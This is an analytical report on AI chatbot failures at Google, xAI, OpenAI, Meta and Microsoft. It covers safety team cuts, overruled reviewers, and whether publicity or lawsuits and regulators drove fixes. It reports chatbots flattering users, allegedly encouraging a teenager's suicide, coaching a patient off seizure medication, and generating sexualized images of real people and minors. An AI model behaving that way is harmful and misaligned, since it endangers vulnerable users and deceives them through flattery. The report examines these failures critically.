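Google had been more cautious in 2020, when it judged an earlier chatbot, Meena, too risky to release, according to three people who knew about the process. After ChatGPT appeared, Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, told executives on its review council to speed up AI projects. Gennai summarized his message to her staff as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line". At a meeting in December 2022, she told the group that products still needed a perfect score on child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

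Google released Bard over its reviewers' objection. The reviewers still had their jobs and had completed their review, so neither lost institutional knowledge nor too little testing explains the decision. The case is limited as evidence about repeat failures because the false claim about the Webb telescope had appeared in an advertisement a month earlier and did not go through this review. Some employees also thought that Google had checked its new products sufficiently and that Bard was safer than its rivals.

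### Departures and reorganizations at Google

Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 the company blocked them from publishing a paper warning that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory text. Gebru left that December after criticizing Google's diversity efforts. She says Google fired her, but the company described her departure differently, according to *Google overhauls ethical AI team*. Mitchell left in February 2021, after Google accused her of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account.

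Google lost two people who understood the risks of language models unusually well. However, their unit evidently focused more on research than on product reviews, and Bard came out two years later. The effect on colleagues may have mattered more, since departures like these can weaken the authority of people who keep their jobs. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that it was "a scary time" for the ethics staff who remained. Another former employee said managers discouraged work on fairness to the point that it affected their performance review.

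Gennai suddenly left her role in January 2024, weeks before the problems with Gemini's images. Google moved 90% of her group into its trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. OODA Loop's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* reports that the group did more than 500 reviews in 2023. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

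Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* cites an unnamed former employee who connects these changes to Gemini. The former employee said that reviewers could ask a product team to run tests, but the team could refuse. The person also said that Google assigned reviews through an online form that had no alerts, sometimes to people without a technical background. Google replied that these were old claims from a single former employee and gave an inaccurate picture of its launches.

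The claim that teams could refuse tests is plausible because it matches what Bloomberg's sources said about voluntary reviews. The former employee's claim that Google no longer cared about fairness does not fit the pictures, because they resulted from a clumsy effort to show more diverse people. The timing also fits the claim poorly, since Google had probably done much of its work on the image generator before January.

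Google made further cuts after the failure. The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024) reports that the company laid off fewer than 10 of about 250 people in one trust and safety group, while asking others to stand by over the weekend to fix problems with Gemini. These layoffs came too late to have caused the failure.

Pichai moved Responsible AI teams into DeepMind in April 2024. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September for the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Members feared that they would lose access to the Gemini developers' work, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Some asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. The company denied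 that the change would affect its safety programs. But if being close to the models helped in 2024, as Pichai argued, moving away from them in 2026 should do some harm.

### xAI's small team and the warnings about Grok

xAI had few safety staff to lose. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post article, report that its AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. The xAI team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so it may not have been responsible for testing Grok's political replies or its pictures of women. The number does support the second route, however, because a team of this size could not have tested every update to a product used by millions of people.

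Workers at xAI saw early on that people were asking Grok for explicit material. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* (2025) summarizes a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with more than 30 current and former employees. Twelve described encountering explicit material, including requests for AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. According to The Present Age, xAI filed no reports of such material in 2024 with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organization that collects these reports.

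One person who worked on Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to "undress" people had been arriving since spring 2025. This person's impression was that Grok complied about 90% of the time, which is close to the 82% that Reuters measured the following January, after xAI's first restrictions.

Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management in meetings and messages that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people who spoke to the Post. But the staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X usually found abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, which would not automatically match a newly generated picture. Neither Musk nor the companies answered the Post's detailed questions.

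In a lawsuit filed in December 2026, the state of New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok tended to produce intimate images, even unprompted, and that management dismissed or ignored them, Infobae reports. The state also alleges that xAI tried to increase this tendency when it updated the model. A judge has yet to assess these claims. The allegation that xAI ignored warnings is consistent with the Post's reporting, but the claim about updates is more serious and would need internal documents or testimony to support it.

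Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced their departures in early December 2025, a few weeks before the surge of sexualized images. They may have been best placed to object to the new editing feature. But xAI had chosen to offer sexual content months earlier, so their departures cannot explain that choice.

After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one developing software to detect abusive content. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that at least 11 engineers and two co-founders said in February 2026 that they were leaving. Musk suggested this was part of an effort to organize the company better. Two former employees told The Verge that staff had become disillusioned with xAI's disregard for safety. OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026) makes a similar criticism,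 but its AI-generated summary relies on press coverage, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI created Superalignment, its best-known safety team, in July 2023 to study how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 OpenAI also closed AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for very capable AI. Neither team would normally have checked a ChatGPT update for flattery. Expert testers had doubts about the April 2025 update, but OpenAI overruled them.

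The Model Behavior team's work was much more relevant to the problem, since it covered ChatGPT's personality and sycophancy. In September 2025, OpenAI merged the team into the larger group responsible for post-training. Joining the group that trained the models may have given its members more influence. The goblins became noticeable two months later, but the timing is too little evidence to blame the merger.

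OpenAI disbanded another group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Seven months later, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a failed behavior test. A company that has closed several safety teams can still stop a launch if its leaders take a bad test result seriously.

In September 2022, Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in new products. This was a month after BlenderBot's offensive replies and two months before it released Galactica. In November 2023, the company split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products.

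Either change could have removed someone who would have objected to the rules allowing romantic talk with children. But Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved these rules, so keeping ethicists on staff did not guarantee an objection.

### Which route the evidence supports

Competition is another possible explanation, because it can cause both staff cuts and hasty launches. Companies rushing to release products might have skipped the same checks even if they had kept all their ethicists. When Montgomery broke up Microsoft's ethics team, he told its members that the pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was very high. Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, wrote in 2023 that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. In January of that year, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Meta employees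 were circulating memos that called for faster approval of AI products. Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews.

Lost memory has the least support of the three routes. Microsoft's technology chief still remembered Tay when Sydney launched. xAI's failures came only months apart, which left little time to forget them. Some knowledge surely disappears when people leave, but there is no well-documented case here of a problem that only departed employees knew about.

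Too little testing explains some failures, most clearly xAI's in July 2025. In other cases, more testers would not have been enough. About 80,000 Google employees tried Bard, and OpenAI gave the update that made ChatGPT flatter users to a sample of ordinary users before the full release. It mattered more whether anyone looked for the right problem and could act on the result.

The evidence best supports the explanation that staff lacked the authority to stop a release, whether they had lost it or never had it. Google's reviewers, OpenAI's testers, Meta's employees and X's safety staff all raised relevant concerns before a release, while they still had their jobs, but could not stop it. Cutting a team makes this worse by removing people who might object and making the others more cautious, but staff were also unable to stop releases at companies that had cut nobody.

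This conclusion may be somewhat too strong because reporters mostly look for ignored warnings after something has gone wrong. If reviewers object to 50 products, managers release them all, and two cause scandals, the public will probably hear about only those two objections. Outsiders can't judge how much weight such warnings deserve without also seeing the objections to products that caused no trouble, which these companies rarely publish.

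## Lawsuits and regulators compared with public embarrassment

Employees at the five companies could seldom stop a release they objected to, so much of the pressure to fix chatbots has come from outside. Outsiders can embarrass a company by publicizing what its chatbot did, or they can use the law, through lawsuits, investigations and bans. The two kinds of pressure differ in how quickly the company makes a change, how long the change lasts, and whether it affects a single output, a rule for the whole product, or the process for releasing new models.

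By early December 2026, courts had decided very little about these companies' chatbots. Nearly everything in the lawsuits is still an allegation.

### How each pressure works

Public embarrassment spreads quickly because it requires little proof. A screenshot of one bad answer can reach millions of people within hours, including advertisers and investors. The company can respond almost as fast by editing a prompt, blocking a phrase or switching off a feature. Once the bad answers stop appearing, most reporters stop covering the story, even if the cause remains.

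An American lawsuit moves much more slowly:

1. The plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out the allegations and what the court should order.
2. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the law would give the plaintiff no claim even if the allegations were true.
3. If the case survives, discovery begins. Each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.
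4. The parties settle or go to trial.
5. If the plaintiff wins, the court can award money. It can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and enforce it for years.

Discovery is the step in a lawsuit most likely to reveal why a failure happened, because it can produce internal documents like those Vaughan had from NASA. But judges often let companies keep these documents confidential, so the public may not see them.

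Regulators can demand evidence without suing first. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) describes the procedure at Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. Ofcom gathers evidence, sends the company a provisional decision and considers its reply before making a final one. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the service.

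Courts can also act within days if the request is narrow. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. The following week, a California judge ordered the company to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order applied to one account, which OpenAI had already suspended, and did not change the chatbot.

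### How long the companies took

The times in this table run from the event in the first column to the first change that outsiders could see.

| Starting point | Main pressure | First visible change | Time | Depth | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's launch, March 2016 | Publicity | Microsoft withdrew the bot | 16 hours | Whole product | Microsoft replaced it with the much more cautious Zo |
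| Bing Chat's launch, February 2023 | Publicity | Limit of five turns per session | 10 days | Product rule | The limit reached 30 by June |
| Launch of Gemini's image generator, February 2024 | Publicity | Google paused pictures of people | About 3 weeks | Whole feature, then launch process | The feature returned after six months, with limits |
| ChatGPT's flattering update, April 2025 | Publicity | OpenAI edited the prompt, then began a rollback | 3 days | Model, then release process | OpenAI kept some of its promises |
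| Wall Street Journal report on Meta's chatbots, April 2025 | Publicity | Teenagers' accounts could not open the character tool | At most 3 days | Product rule | The written standards stayed the same until August |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025 | Publicity | xAI promised to review prompt changes | 1 day | Release process | Another faulty update went live in July |
| Grok's faulty update, July 2025 | Publicity | xAI disabled Grok on X | 16 hours | Whole product | Grok posted offensive replies again in 2026 |
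| The Verge's article on "spicy" videos, August 2025 | Publicity | X limited image creation to paying users | About 156 days | Product rule | Users could still make such images by other routes |
| Reuters' questions about Meta's standards, August 2025 | Publicity | Meta removed the passages on children | Before publication | Written rule | Meta kept the revised text secret |
| The Raine family's lawsuit, August 2025 | Lawsuit and publicity | OpenAI launched parental controls | 34 days | Product feature | Still in place in October 2026 |
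| Grok's image of two girls, December 2025 | Publicity and regulators | X limited image creation to paying users | 11 or 12 days | Product rule | Users could still make such images by other routes |
| The Guardian's report on health answers, January 2026 | Publicity | Google removed answers to two queries | Within the month | One output | Reworded queries still worked |

Bad publicity led to some change within about a month in nine of the ten cases where it was the main pressure. The exception is Grok's "spicy" videos, a feature the company had released on purpose and was still promoting. Bad publicity seems to work best when a company did not want the behavior.

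The Sydney case shows how much publicity matters. Before Bing's chatbot launched, a user in India had reported very similar behavior on a support forum, but the complaint alone produced no known change. Microsoft limited Bing's conversations ten days after the launch, 86 days after that complaint.

Publicity sometimes led to more than shallow fixes. OpenAI's sycophancy tests, xAI's promised reviews and Google's common launch requirements all concerned how the companies release products, and no court had ordered them. But nobody outside the companies could enforce these promises. Less than two months after xAI made its promise, another update reached the public without an adequate check.

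### The Raine lawsuit and ChatGPT's parental controls

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, about four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and isolated him from his family. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company.

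The family's *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including strict product liability, which requires a plaintiff to show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. OpenAI denies responsibility. It attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

The suit also asked for product changes, including mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (Godoy, 2025) also reports a request for warnings about psychological dependency.

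OpenAI announced parental controls in early September and launched them on September 29. OpenAI developed them with Common Sense Media, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025). The controls gave the Raines only part of what they had asked for. Reuters' *OpenAI launches parental controls in ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the controls work only if a parent and a teenager agree to link their accounts. Teenagers can unlink them at any time, though ChatGPT then notifies the parent, according to Thurrott. Parents cannot read the conversations but can receive an alert if the system detects "acute distress".

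A teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts has an obvious reason not to link an account. OpenAI's age prediction software, which estimates whether a user is under 18, does not depend on linked accounts. The company said in September 2025 that it was developing the software and began introducing it in January 2026. Because the estimate can be wrong, it still falls short of the verification the family wanted.

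Both changes came before any ruling. OpenAI may also have started work on them before the suit, since about a week is little time to plan and announce such a product.

### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

Many similar suits followed. On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered 13 cases to be coordinated in San Francisco, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and reports that he put them on hold until the court assigned a trial judge. Coordination lets the families share discovery instead of requesting the same documents in separate cases. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the common issue is whether GPT-4o was a defective product.

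OpenAI confirmed the date of GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT one day before this order, so the order cannot have caused the retirement. The lawsuits might have contributed, since families had filed many of them months earlier.

A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT supported his belief that his mother was spying on him. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause the case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling does not mean that the judge accepted the claims.

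OpenAI's broadest defense appears in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). If courts generally accepted this argument, many of the families' claims would fail regardless of what the chatbot had said. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs amended their complaints and that OpenAI was again asking for dismissal on November 25.

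### Suits that followed a fix

Some lawsuits came after OpenAI had changed the product. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died on about February 12, 2026, a day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Her parents sued in October. They allege that the model drew up a schedule for stopping her seizure medicine over about 25 days and sometimes encouraged her not to tell her doctors. The New York Times found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

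OpenAI replied that the model was an older version that is no longer available. That is relevant to whether the same thing could happen again, but not to whether the company should still have been offering the model that January. By then OpenAI had had a less sycophantic model for five months, but it still offered GPT-4o because users had complained. Public pressure does not always favor the safer product, and in this case it was the lawsuits that pushed OpenAI toward it.

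The Wan family also uses OpenAI's published rules against it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the Model Spec firmly prohibits reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on regulated medical advice carries less authority. The family argues in its complaint that OpenAI knew how to set a hard limit and should have set one for medication. This is a reasonable way to hold a company to its priorities, but it may make companies less willing to publish their rules. Meta kept its content standards secret, so nobody could cite them against the company until they leaked.

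Another lawsuit raises the question of whether OpenAI's parental controls were enough. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on April 22, 2026, almost seven months after the company introduced them. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents allege he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that OpenAI alerted nobody. They want the company to restrict children's access until an independent party has verified that ChatGPT is safe. Parents can receive alerts only if the family has linked its accounts. If the allegations are true, the case exposes a gap that was always likely because the controls are optional.

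### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had sued in June. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) says the eight states accuse the company of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for endangering the health or safety of the community. Some also want it to delete data allegedly collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*

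The states also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. This request goes far beyond the usual subjects of consumer law, since it would affect what the company may build as well as how it releases a chatbot. Such an order may be hard to obtain because a judge would need a test of whether a model's values are acceptable, and researchers have not agreed on one.

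Many of the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states respond that added safeguards do not prove the chatbot is now safe enough, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. OpenAI says it has built in protections for teenagers and will keep improving them.

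OpenAI's own figures suggest some progress. Tom's Hardware reports that newer models met the company's safety standards in 99% of long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for earlier versions. But GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OpenAI's self-harm test than the model before it. These results don't show whether the lawsuits caused the improvement.

### Meta's companions and the Character.AI cases

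Meta removed the passage on romantic talk with children from its standards because of a Reuters reporter's questions, after a letter from attorneys general in May 2025 had failed to get it removed. The comparison is a little unfair to the attorneys general, who did not have the document and so could not ask about exact sentences as Reuters could.

The day after the story ran, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and asked Meta for internal records. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. Such orders do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

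In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to a wider group of AI companies that also included Microsoft. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, their letter cited at least six deaths and demanded protection against "sycophantic and delusional" answers. Such a letter cannot compel a company to act, but if the company later claims that it did not know of a danger, a plaintiff can produce the letter as evidence that it was warned.

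When Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, it had already faced bad press, letters and federal inquiries, and a child safety trial was approaching. Meta gave a reason other than these. The timing suggests that the trial influenced the decision, but there is no way to measure how much.

Character.AI, a smaller company whose users talk to invented characters, faced lawsuits earlier. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over the death of her teenage son. Bloomberg Government noted when the Raines sued that the judge in Garcia's case had allowed most of the claims to proceed and had rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected its chatbot's output. About a year after the first suit, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18.

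This change, which came before any trial, was one of the biggest to any chatbot because it removed the product's main use for a whole group of customers. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle the Garcia case and others (Tech Justice Law, 2026), so no court decided whether its chatbot had contributed to the deaths. A settlement can give a family money sooner, but it usually ends discovery and sets no precedent on liability for the next family.

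### Regulators and bans after Grok's images

In January 2026, X faced publicity and legal pressure over Grok's images at almost the same time:

- January 5: Ofcom contacted X and set a deadline of January 9 for an explanation.
- January 8 or 9: X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users.
- January 12: Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- January 14: X announced that Grok's account could no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

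Malaysia and Indonesia also announced temporary bans on Grok, and Rankin describes the limit to paying users as a response to the bans and investigations. Each of X's changes came within a few days of a step by Ofcom, so Ofcom probably had some influence. But press coverage also peaked that week. Publicity alone had not been enough to prompt changes the previous August, though the January scandal was far larger.

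Ofcom said it would treat the case "as a matter of the highest priority", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Nine months later the case had reached the decision phase, and Grok still produced sexualized images when prompted, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X had changed its age checks by then.

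Britain's Online Safety Act already requires something close to a pre-launch check: a service must carry out a new risk assessment before making a significant change. Ofcom is investigating, among other things, whether X did so. Releasing an image editor to every user looks like such a change. The requirement would have been most useful in December 2025, before the images appeared, but a regulator usually learns that an assessment is missing only after something has gone wrong.

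The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create. In an opinion piece, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that the act should have helped prevent the scandal, but X's risk reports never assessed Grok. The European Commission, which enforces the act, was still investigating on December 3 and has not announced a finding against X over Grok.

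Lawmakers moved faster than the investigators. The EU's member states and Parliament used a revision of the bloc's AI law to ban systems that undress people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. Companies may no longer put such systems on the market, put them into service or use them in the EU, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. The ban applies to every company, whereas X's changes in January applied mainly to one account on its platform.

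The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* notes that these requests do not mean any of the companies has broken the law.

### American suits over Grok

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on November 23, 2026, under their consumer protection laws. Virginia claims X made "false, deceptive or misleading" statements in January about its new limits on editing. It also says charging for image generation did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable".

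The claim about the January statements connects public embarrassment with legal pressure. Bad publicity leads a company to announce a fix, and consumer protection law can then hold it responsible for that announcement if the fix doesn't work. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. SpaceXSI maintains that it acted promptly.

New Mexico sued Musk and xAI on December 1. According to Infobae, the complaint makes six claims, including that Grok practiced law and medicine without authorization. It also alleges that the companies trained Grok on X users' photographs without telling them. A News reports that New Mexico seeks a permanent injunction, the companies' profits and $5,000 for each willful violation.

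Such penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. New Mexico alleges dozens of sexualized images of its residents. If a court counted 50 images as one violation each, the total would be $250,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. Virginia asks for $2,500 per violation, so 10,000 violations would cost $25 million. An injunction or an order to give up profits could therefore matter more than the fines.

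Victims have also sued on their own, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, and minors who filed a class action (listed by AI Law Wiki as *Doe v. X.AI Corp*) in March 2026. According to *Grok stories* (Masnick and Bode, 2026), one plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at age 11.

In July 2026 xAI responded by suing one of its users. It argued that he had broken its terms of service and should pay what his victims' lawsuits cost the company. Users who make such images are responsible for them and may be guilty of serious crimes. But moving the cost to them would give xAI less financial reason to build a better safeguard.

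In the filing, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. The company had an interest in publicizing these figures. It reportedly sent no reports in 2024. If both report counts are right, xAI now reports much more than it did, though partly because Grok produced many more images.

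### Defamation suits over false answers

Defamation suits concern false statements that damage someone's reputation. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted six such American suits over AI answers by November 7, 2025. Google faced three, and Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI faced one each.

The early outcomes were mixed. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 over a false claim about a radio host, partly because ChatGPT warns users that it makes mistakes. Meta settled in August 2025 with Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the attack on the US Capitol. He became an adviser to the company on political bias. The German ruling of June 2026 against Google over AI Overviews is a rare finding of liability.

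A company can often deal with a defamation complaint by blocking answers about one person. This resembles Google's removal of two health queries, and it does little to protect the next person. The German ruling could have a wider effect if other courts follow it, because Google cannot predict whom its next false answer will name.

### Where the main cases stood in early December 2026

| Case | Start | Latest known stage | Finding so far |
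|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI | October 2024 | Agreed to settle, January 2026 | None on liability |
| Raine and other coordinated suits against OpenAI | From August 2025 | Coordinated in San Francisco | None on liability |
| Soelberg estate against OpenAI | Around the end of 2025 | Survived a request to dismiss | None on liability |
| Florida State University suits against OpenAI | 2026 | OpenAI has asked for dismissal | None on liability |
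| Eight states against OpenAI | October 14, 2026 | Early | None |
| Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok | January 12, 2026 | Decision phase in October | None announced by mid-October |
| European Commission's investigation of X over Grok | January 2026 | Open on December 3 | None |
| Virginia and Oregon against Musk's companies | November 23, 2026 | Early | None |
| New Mexico against Musk and xAI | December 1, 2026 | Early | None |

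An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026 that the agency is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, though this too is an inquiry and not a finding.

### Telling the two pressures apart

Most lawsuits over chatbots also bring bad publicity. The Raine suit was widely reported on the day the family filed it. The Virginia and Oregon complaints, in turn, draw heavily on press investigations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of OpenAI's 34-day response came from fear of a verdict rather than fear of bad press.

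The effect of the law is easier to see in cases with much less publicity. X has begun sending Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. Ofcom (2026) announced the first in October. X had become faster at handling the content, but Ofcom was still concerned about how well X removed illegal material. Separately, the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. About seven months later, the EU accepted the measures X proposed to correct the violations, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that Musk is still fighting the fine with the US government's support.

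Neither case concerns Grok, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots. But they show that a regulator can make a company report regularly to an outside body that can punish it. Bad publicity has not led any of the five companies to do this. A company can't simply wait for the coverage to end if it has to report every three months.

There is less evidence on whether legal pressure makes changes last longer. OpenAI's parental controls were still in place after a year, while Microsoft began relaxing Bing's turn limits after four days. But Bing's limits annoyed ordinary users, whereas OpenAI had little reason to remove controls that affect only families who choose them. A better test would be a restriction that a company would drop if a court did not require it. No court has yet imposed one on these five companies' chatbots.

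Internal documents could show why the companies acted. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to preserve everything related to Grok through the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Those records might show whether managers limited the images because of Ofcom's deadline, the national bans or the newspapers. If the investigation is still open in December, the Commission will need to have collected the records by then or extend the order.
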